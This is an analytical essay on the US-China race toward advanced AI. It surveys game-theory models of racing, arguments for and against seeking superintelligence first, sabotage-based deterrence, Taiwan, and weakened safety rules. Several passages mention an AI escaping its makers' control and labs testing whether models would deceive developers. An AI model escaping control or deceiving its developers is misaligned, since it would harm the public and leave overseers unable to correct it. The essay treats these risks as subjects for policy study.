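The special rights attached to a government's stake matter more than its size. In 2021 a Chinese state entity bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. When the US government allowed US Steel's sale to a Japanese buyer, it took a "golden share" that gives the president a veto over some of the company's decisions. A government could ask for a similar right over the release of a dangerous model, but the American proposals so far have been about money.

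OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation, and has suggested that other AI companies do the same. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that Sam Altman argued this would give the public a share of the profits. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into children's savings accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. Trump later told TIME that he "might" have the government take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

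Such a stake could make the government a worse regulator, because it would lose money whenever it delayed a release or ordered a laboratory to switch off a model, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* warns of a related danger, that a government shareholder may push a company to make decisions for political reasons.

A state has more reason than a private shareholder to care about an AI disaster. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure. A private investor would lose at most the value of its shares, but a government would also have to deal with the harm to its citizens. Governments can act on that concern without owning shares, however. Washington can already restrict a model by law or licence, and Beijing can give its companies orders.

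## Why would a race make AI less safe?

A government or company that fears an AI disaster may still take risks if it expects caution to let a rival win. Game theorists have built simple mathematical models of this problem. The models help show which beliefs make competitors careless, but they can't predict how likely a disaster is, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them.

### Two teams and one disaster

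*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the best-known of these models. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

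A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with one ahead by D. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, because it has to make up for its lower capability. The follower would then win, and its AI would be safe with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it holds back, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower values that at s × (1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as

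s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can afford safety of D/e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e. If it were any more careful, the follower would cut corners and overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. A few examples show how much depends on the two numbers:

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
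| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

D is the lead divided by the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose full precautions would delay a laboratory by 20 months. A two-month lead would then give a D of 0.1, and the American lead of four to eight months in mid-2026 would give a D of 0.2 to 0.4. The 20 months is an invented figure, however. If full precautions took ten years, a lead that looks comfortable on a chart of test scores would be tiny.

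### What the race framing changes

Someone who says that the loser of the AI race will live in permanent subjection is putting enmity (e) close to 1. With a lead of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent. With a lead of 0.1, the same change matters less because the race is already about as dangerous as it can be at an enmity of 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States is ahead, how careful it can be depends on how much China's leaders would mind an American victory. American speeches about "global dominance" give them a reason to mind it more. Similar Chinese speeches would do less harm in this model, unless China took the lead.

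The race framing also stresses how small the lead is. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, but the leader believes its lead is 0.1 because it has so often heard that its rival is catching up. It will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 per cent.

In this model, a larger lead does allow more safety, which supports the argument that America should get further ahead and then use its lead to be more cautious. But how it gets ahead matters. If export controls doubled the lead D from 0.1 to 0.2 but also made the follower hostile enough to double e from 0.5 to 1, the level of safety the leader could maintain would not change.

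### More teams and more information

For races with more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than recklessness, and it always makes the race safer. When µ is close to 0, every team drops all its precautions because no team can win otherwise.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. With µ and e both at 1 and all capabilities known, the model gives an average risk of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, since the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

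"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that teams' knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In one example, two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and capability can add up to twice as much to a team's chances as abandoning safety (µ = 2). If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 per cent, and if each knows both, it is 42 per cent. A strong team that doesn't know its rival's capability has little reason to skimp on safety, but it will do so if it knows the rival is just behind.

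Openness between the teams can lower the risk when there is less enmity. If µ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when both know everything. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and they add that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that the danger of openness depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins. In the 2023 model, the weaker team sometimes wins, and "decisiveness" measures how much the score matters. At a decisiveness of 1, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52 per cent of the time; at 50, it wins more than 99 per cent of the time. With infinite decisiveness,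 the model reproduces the earlier D/e formula, which is a useful check.

In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, more decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Letting teams know each other's capability is riskier than secrecy only in very decisive races. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness becomes the riskier option at a decisiveness of about 6, where a team with a score 0.1 higher wins roughly 65 per cent of the time. Below that level, openness is safer because a team that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Saying that even a tiny lead in AI will settle everything implies that the race is decisive, so it can make competitors less careful whether or not it is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype about rapid and certain progress for this reason.

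They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to build their own, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. They use Sputnik to illustrate the danger of openness. The launch publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the US government sped up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. These cases fit the model well, but they are a weak test of it because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

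The danger also grows if the loser's AI can cause a disaster, because each side gains less from being careful when a careless rival may ruin both anyway. This seems closer to the real situation, where several laboratories are testing powerful systems at once.

### The frustrated follower

A close race between teams that can see each other is the most dangerous kind in the models so far, but not always in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

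A follower that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can often match its rival's performance with a safer version. A follower between these two positions may be the most dangerous. If it badly wants to avoid losing and its technology gives it a fair chance of winning, it may gamble at once on something it barely understands. The leader may then rush too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

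This complicates the case for holding China back. Controls that left Chinese laboratories far behind might make them give up, but controls that left them frustrated and still capable might make them compete harder. They seem closer to the second situation, since they lag by several months and have models good enough to compete for customers. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that anyone should help a follower catch up. They would rather reduce enmity, since more enmity never lowered the risk in their results.

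They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example, where enmity between the states is low, both use their most powerful technology at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above 17 per cent the follower can wait, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore tempt both states to use a technology they had been leaving alone. A larger improvement would be worthwhile, as would a small one if the states were already using the technology.

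### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, says that students who learn about the dangers of superintelligence often ask why anyone is still building it. The essay disputes a common answer, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

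*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models when a race would make AI less safe. Two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A and the other gets a smaller benefit B. Each has an even chance of winning if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a lower chance, x. If either speeds up, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

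A country that speeds up alone raises its expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, which makes the gain 20. The outcome then depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 20:

| Choice | If the cost is 10 | If the cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
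| One speeds up alone | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both speed up | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, each country should speed up whatever the other does. With a cost of 30, each should speed up only if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is this kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. They say anyone who believes superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race should also believe the race would be extremely dangerous.

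A promise alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would want to break it. In a trust dilemma, both sides want to keep the promise if they can check that the other is keeping it. The race framing makes a trust dilemma look like a prisoner's dilemma by exaggerating A − B and leaving out c. It also makes trust harder to build because it presents the other side as having already sped up.

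In the RAND model, both countries speeding up is always a stable outcome, however harmful a catastrophe would be. This follows from the assumption that the second country to speed up adds no further danger. If it did add danger, and the extra harm to each country were more than 20 in this example, a country would do better to keep its normal pace even if its rival sped up. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

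In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round and earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier if AGI seems far off, because the countries then care more about those earnings. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, where speeding up alone gains 20 and costs 10. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds only if it earns each country at least 10 more per round than speeding up alone would. If the chance is 10 per cent, just over 1 more is enough. Officials who expect AGI within a few years therefore have more reason to race than officials who expect it in thirty, even if both fear a disaster equally.

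Models from 2026 reach opposite conclusions, largely because they treat catastrophe differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each side wants only to maximise its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, safety work slows progress, so both sides cut it to the minimum. That result follows almost directly from the assumption, because a side that puts no value on avoiding disaster has no reason to slow down for safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once he adds risks that accumulate over time. The disagreement is therefore more about how large the danger is and whether governments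 believe in it than about game theory.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

The percentages in the model by Armstrong and colleagues are so alarming because it assumes that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which few people believe of real AI. Suppose instead that a completely reckless team would cause a disaster only 10 per cent of the time. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the follower would overtake whenever it could, because winning recklessly would be far better than losing. To stay ahead, the leader would have to limit its safety level to 0.1, half as much as before. The chance of disaster would then be 9 per cent, still an extraordinary risk to take with everyone's lives. A less dangerous technology lowers the overall risk of the race, but it also leads the teams to take fewer precautions.

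The models also rest on the assumption that safety slows a team down, which is only partly true. Customers do not want a model that invents facts or deletes their files. Training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, made chatbots much easier to sell. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* similarly said of the Armstrong model that teams may need some safety to be effective at all. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that managing risk should be a core part of a competitive national strategy. Carelessness can also delay a team. Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents could cause a public backlash and stall development, and Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales in June 2026 when the US government worried about a jailbreak.

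If a team could take the first half of all precautions without slowing down, a leader with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5 could maintain safety of 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the risk would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. However, the precautions that pay for themselves are mostly those that customers notice. Months spent checking whether a model would deceive its developers or help someone make a biological weapon do much less for sales, so competition is likely to reduce the work that matters most for preventing a catastrophe.

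Treating each country as one team fits the United States less well than China, and fits neither perfectly. The leading American laboratories compete with one another and are often closer to each other in capability than to any Chinese company. In the Armstrong model, a leader has to worry about the rival with the lowest ratio of D, the leader's advantage over that rival, to e, the enmity between them. That rival could be a Chinese laboratory that is well behind but very hostile, or an American one that is only weeks behind and wants the same customers. If the American laboratory has the lowest ratio, holding China back will not make the leader more careful.

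*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies with no foreign rival. It was written after Dario Amodei and other chief executives called in September 2026 for slower development of frontier AI. In the model, each company can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the better AI model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, they can restrain themselves without government intervention, because each knows that the other may start racing again. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

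The companies in the model care only about their own profits, so they gain from restraint only when the risk of disaster is high. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced and by 10 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. In a simple version of the model, both are better off racing unless the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 10 per cent a year. Companies that also cared about the rest of humanity would stop racing at a much lower risk. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but even very fast research does not rule out a race.

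Secrecy does more harm among AI companies than in the Armstrong model. A company that can improve an AI system privately for some time before release can build a lead before its competitor notices and responds, which makes breaking a joint slowdown more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues warned that competitors who know each other's strength may take more risks, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react. Because AI companies can adjust as they go, a company that can see its competitor's unreleased systems has less reason to fear losing the lead by slowing down.

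## Is it in a state's interest to reach superintelligence first?

Game theorists take a government's hopes and fears as given and work out how it would behave, but whether racing is wise depends on whether those hopes and fears are justified. People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually rely on four premises: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a hostile autocracy would abuse that advantage, that rivals will carry on even if America stops, and that America could use part of its lead to work on safety. Some opponents accept nearly all of this and still conclude that racing would be a mistake, even for the likely winner.

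### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons and predicts that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman, who quote this prediction, think it depends on two conditions. The leading state's military power would have to leap ahead almost at once, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States could not dominate a country that could still destroy American cities. Supporters of racing expect automated AI research to produce the leap, and they expect new ways of finding submarines and stopping missiles to overcome deterrence.

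An autocracy with such an advantage might never lose it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to obey, but machines could replace them. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable. Even a government that does not care about democracy would have a reason to win, because any state would be in grave danger if a rival could overpower it. Chinese leaders who accepted the first premise would therefore have the same reason to race as American ones.

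If rivals will not stop, restraint achieves little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that not building powerful AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example of how this premise can justify it. Suppose American officials are about to finish a superintelligence and think they have a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. They also think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they stop, which they regard as no better than human extinction. By their estimates, finishing carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for stopping, so a government that puts its own survival first will finish.

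The fourth premise makes racing look compatible with caution. Aschenbrenner writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country well ahead of its rival, unlike one that is level, could slow down at the critical moment and work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Supporters have other reasons for speed that do not depend on China. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and any delay to useful AI will mean more deaths of that kind. Safety researchers may also need powerful systems to make progress. *Against racing to AGI* explains that results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and that strong systems could do some of the alignment research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety work.

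### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei's position shows how someone can fear both superintelligence and coming second in the race to build it. In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy" to give allied democracies "robust military superiority". In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made export controls even more important. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* unkindly summed up his view as preferring to live under all-powerful American AI rather than all-powerful Chinese AI.

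His company, Anthropic, took the same position. Testifying for it in the Senate in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, said that democracies must lead in AI. Ferguson quotes its goal of a 12 to 24 month lead, well above the four to eight months that testers measured that summer.

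By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that AI companies must slow down, because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He did not ask them to stop training models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually worldwide. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". He asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation.

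These two demands are compatible only if America can use its lead to slow down without falling behind. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese laboratories continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by one month every two months, so it lasts a year. During that year the Americans do six months' worth of development, which gives them six extra months for safety work. On this simple view, a lead allows a delay exactly as long as the lead itself.

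ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to think that America's lead could allow it a longer slowdown than the current gap suggests. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow the Americans so closely. It compares this to cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying just behind the leader. If American developers slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to follow.

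How much of its lead America would lose by slowing down depends on the method. ChinaTalk judges that limits on computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Each further improvement in AI requires multiplying the computing power, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than that share suggests. Delaying the release of finished models would reduce the lead even less, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait for them too. But it would only give testers more time, and would not slow improvement in the models' capabilities. American delays would also slow Chinese laboratories less as they drew level, because they would have nobody left to follow.

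A lead makes superintelligence safer only if the state that holds it uses the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed America would do so. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

Increasing the American lead is also difficult, because China supplies rare earths for American weapons and many components for American data centres. NDTV reports that under a truce reached in 2025, Beijing guaranteed the supply of rare earths in return for lower tariffs, and harsher American measures could end that arrangement.

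Amodei's last step, worldwide coordination, would need China's consent, and a plan for a lead "as large as possible" gives China little reason to agree. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked his essay within two days. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington must be ready to use threats to get Beijing to accept a mutual deal.

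### How a winner could lose

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. They conclude that the American government would still have to avoid three dangers to benefit from winning the race: China could go to war to stop it, the government could lose control of what it builds, and American democracy might not survive the government's success.

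The decisive advantage makes losing control both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could defeat the country that built it. It would also have to outperform every rival's AI, which suggests it would have improved extremely fast. Its makers would then have little time to check whether the methods that controlled earlier versions still worked.

Safety researchers need powerful systems to study, but they also need time with each one. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a race that doubles the speed of development and so halves the time researchers have to study each generation. Much of their work is testing models for dangerous behaviour, which helps little if the race keeps a laboratory from stopping when a model fails. Even if alignment were solved, an obedient superintelligence could still serve a would-be dictator, or a rival's fear of it could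 provoke a war.

Would-be dictators exist in democracies too. Katzke and Futerman note that the few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, which would make a coup far easier. A race increases the danger because speed and secrecy leave the public no chance to set conditions. Supporters could reply that American democracy survived the Manhattan Project, which was also rushed and secret, but an atomic bomb is of little use for governing a country, while a superintelligence could replace police and officials.

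Rendall and colleagues add that a country that starts a race may lose it. It may also win and then have its model stolen. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can withstand the most determined state hackers. They say AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. They also doubt that a one-step lead would be enough for domination. If America needed a fifteen-step lead, a rival could prevent it by occasionally stealing a model.

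They sum up their case in a table of payoffs, which they revise as they go. Each row here gives the value of the four possible outcomes to one country:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
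| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made up these numbers and warn that only their order matters. The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. So is the second, because racing still scores higher than holding back, whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The dangers of a race therefore don't by themselves give either country a reason not to race. The incentive to race weakens only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lone racer could dominate the world. It reverses only when they add the benefits of cooperation, and even then only for a country that expects its rival to hold back.

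Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table may understate their case against racing. It counts the dangers only when both countries race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. It also treats being left behind as the worst outcome, while a footnote admits that extinction may be substantially worse. If a two-sided race were worth less than 0, the value of being left behind, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival raced. With the table's current numbers, a country that is certain its rival will race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether that is right, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

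### Would a rival strike first?

Racing could lead to war if China saw that it was about to lose. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States. If Chinese spies can steal American research, China will keep up and America will have gained little. If they can't, China's leaders may prefer to attack data centres and chip factories before the United States builds superintelligence. They could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope that America would not respond with nuclear weapons.

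The United States could escape this dilemma if China didn't realise what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide its progress, but a project of that size would show up in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. China might also choose not to attack because it still hoped to win, but that would require a close race, in which the United States would have no time to slow down for safety. A lead long enough to allow that time may therefore make China desperate enough to attack.

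Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think governments could use this danger to deter one another. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China, but in "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, the three argued against racing for superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* describes their proposal, called mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so none should try. The rivals would start with covert action, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

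Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence could last. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the number of machines that a project needs, so eventually there may be no large data centre to hit. Laboratories may also learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, which would leave missiles as the only threat. A government would have to judge from outside whether a particular building held a forbidden project, and a wrong guess could start a nuclear war. The threat also wouldn't deter a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously enough to expect an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because it could give researchers several more years and because a race brings its own risk of nuclear war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are blunter in their response, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

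Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either power would attack. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not do enough damage. They also cite a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 are only weak evidence that a state would, because the countries that hosted them had no nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might attack if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop a much smaller shift in power.

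The political scientist James Fearon questions whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles even from a superintelligence. He also asks how anyone can usefully define a machine that, by assumption, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were dangerous before modern medicine, even though they were hard to conceive of then.

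If Fearon is right about deterrence, a nuclear power that comes second will keep its independence. It would then have less reason to race or to attack a rival that was ahead. This would not guarantee peace, because a state that wrongly suspected its missiles were vulnerable might still prepare to launch them at the first sign of an attack. Two governments could also go to war with each expecting to win, because they cannot measure AI capability the way they count missiles.

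### Taiwan

China could hurt the American effort without attacking America, because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips in Taiwan. Ferguson thinks a crisis over the island is much closer than most experts assume. He suggests Xi Jinping may expect the United States to act before China finishes its military build-up. Anthropic's Mythos model, which found serious flaws in widely used software, would have strengthened that fear. In Ferguson's view, the longer China waits, the greater the risk of a disastrous American cyberattack.

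Ferguson does not think China would need to invade Taiwan. He suggests, following the analyst Eyck Freymann, that Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. The war with Iran has depleted American stocks of some weapons, which makes resistance harder. American and Taiwanese officials have threatened to destroy TSMC's factories if China takes the island, but Ferguson finds the threat hollow because those factories give America its large advantage in computing.

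Ferguson's account does not fit well with Beijing's refusal to buy most of the H200s it could have bought. Denying America TSMC's chips would be a better motive, since that would work even if the factories closed. But it would be worth a war only to a government convinced that superintelligence was near and that it was losing, and Beijing does not yet seem convinced of either. Rendall and colleagues make the more modest claim that an AI race would make an ordinary crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, which is plausible whatever Xi thinks about AI.

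### What the two sides really disagree about

Critics of racing disagree about whether reaching superintelligence first would give a state a decisive advantage. Many reject the idea. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in models would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If he is right, there is much less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman accept the advantage in full but still oppose racing, arguing that a greater advantage gives rivals more reason to attack and makes losing control more dangerous. Some supporters of racing also consider superintelligence dangerous. Amodei fears it enough to want his own industry to slow down.

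The main disagreement is over the third premise, what rivals would do if America held back. *Against racing to AGI* makes the strongest claim for restraint, that a country refraining from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, but Amodei expects rivals to carry on anyway. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong response to one of his earlier essays, supports the export controls he favors but objects that he endorses racing and rules out most alternatives on the ground that others will go ahead regardless.

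In Katzke and Futerman's example, officials see a 10 per cent risk in finishing their superintelligence and a 20 per cent risk in stopping, so they should finish. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent, they should stop. They should also stop, even without an agreement, if haste and the threat of war raised the risk of finishing to 25 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but some depend on things governments could investigate.

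The answer depends partly on how early a government could detect a rival's project. Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI, which would make an agreement easy to check. This is doubtful, because the leading American laboratories hope to reach superintelligence by improving their commercial models in the same data centres. Governments could test the claim by having experts try to identify training runs from outside, at data centres whose owners cooperate. If the experts could spot a forbidden run months before it finished, America could stop first, keep its advantage in chips and start again if China cheated. If detection took longer than America's lead would last, America could rely much less on a Chinese promise.

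It would also help to know how fast Chinese laboratories move without an American model to follow. If they slow down when American companies delay releases, the United States can show some restraint without an agreement and still stay ahead. If they keep their pace, ChinaTalk's estimate is too optimistic and restraint will shrink the American lead faster.

China's current behaviour is useful evidence too, but it cannot show how Beijing would respond to an offer it has not received. A small reciprocal step, such as a short delay to one kind of training, which both sides could verify, would reveal more. If America raced openly and China then did the same, it would be harder to tell whether China would have raced anyway.

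## Has the race framing weakened safety rules?

Since 2024, opponents of AI safety rules in the United States have regularly warned that such rules would help China. Politicians later rejected or softened several of these rules, but most also had commercial, legal or ideological reasons for doing so. Whether the race framing mattered depends on what they would have done without it.

### Win first, tidy up later

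In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it is a mistake even for a government that cares only about national security. In his view, the policy makes sense only if extra speed brings a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and winning the race adds more security than dropping the rules takes away.

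On the first condition, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in users' votes on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, despite America's much greater computing power. These figures are old, and users' votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks, but the government tests of 2026 also found that the American lead was a matter of months. A few months of extra speed therefore bring little advantage unless AI starts to improve itself.

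Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies down is weaker. Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. Both examples show that efficient regulation is faster than slow regulation, but AI companies are comparing regulation with none at all. Abiri also reports that Baidu had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while Chinese regulators finished a security assessment. He mentions this as evidence that China regulates AI, but it also shows that rules can delay a company by about as long as the whole American lead.

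The third part of the argument is the most convincing because it holds even if rules are expensive. Unregulated models can help hackers and propagandists now and may soon help people make biological weapons. A country that skips safeguards gains only a few months before its rivals have the same dangerous abilities, and some of the harm could be permanent. If both countries skip safeguards to get ahead, neither gains a lasting lead.

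Abiri finds plenty of evidence of this reasoning in the United States, where companies and politicians state it openly. Google, for example, told the White House in 2025 that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. For China, he has to infer motives from published rules. Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement and relaxed a demand for accurate output between the draft and final versions of their 2023 measures on generative AI, but they kept security assessments and censorship. They may have loosened the rules because they feared slowing Chinese companies, or because they realized the draft was unworkable.

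### The fight over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 a campaign website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

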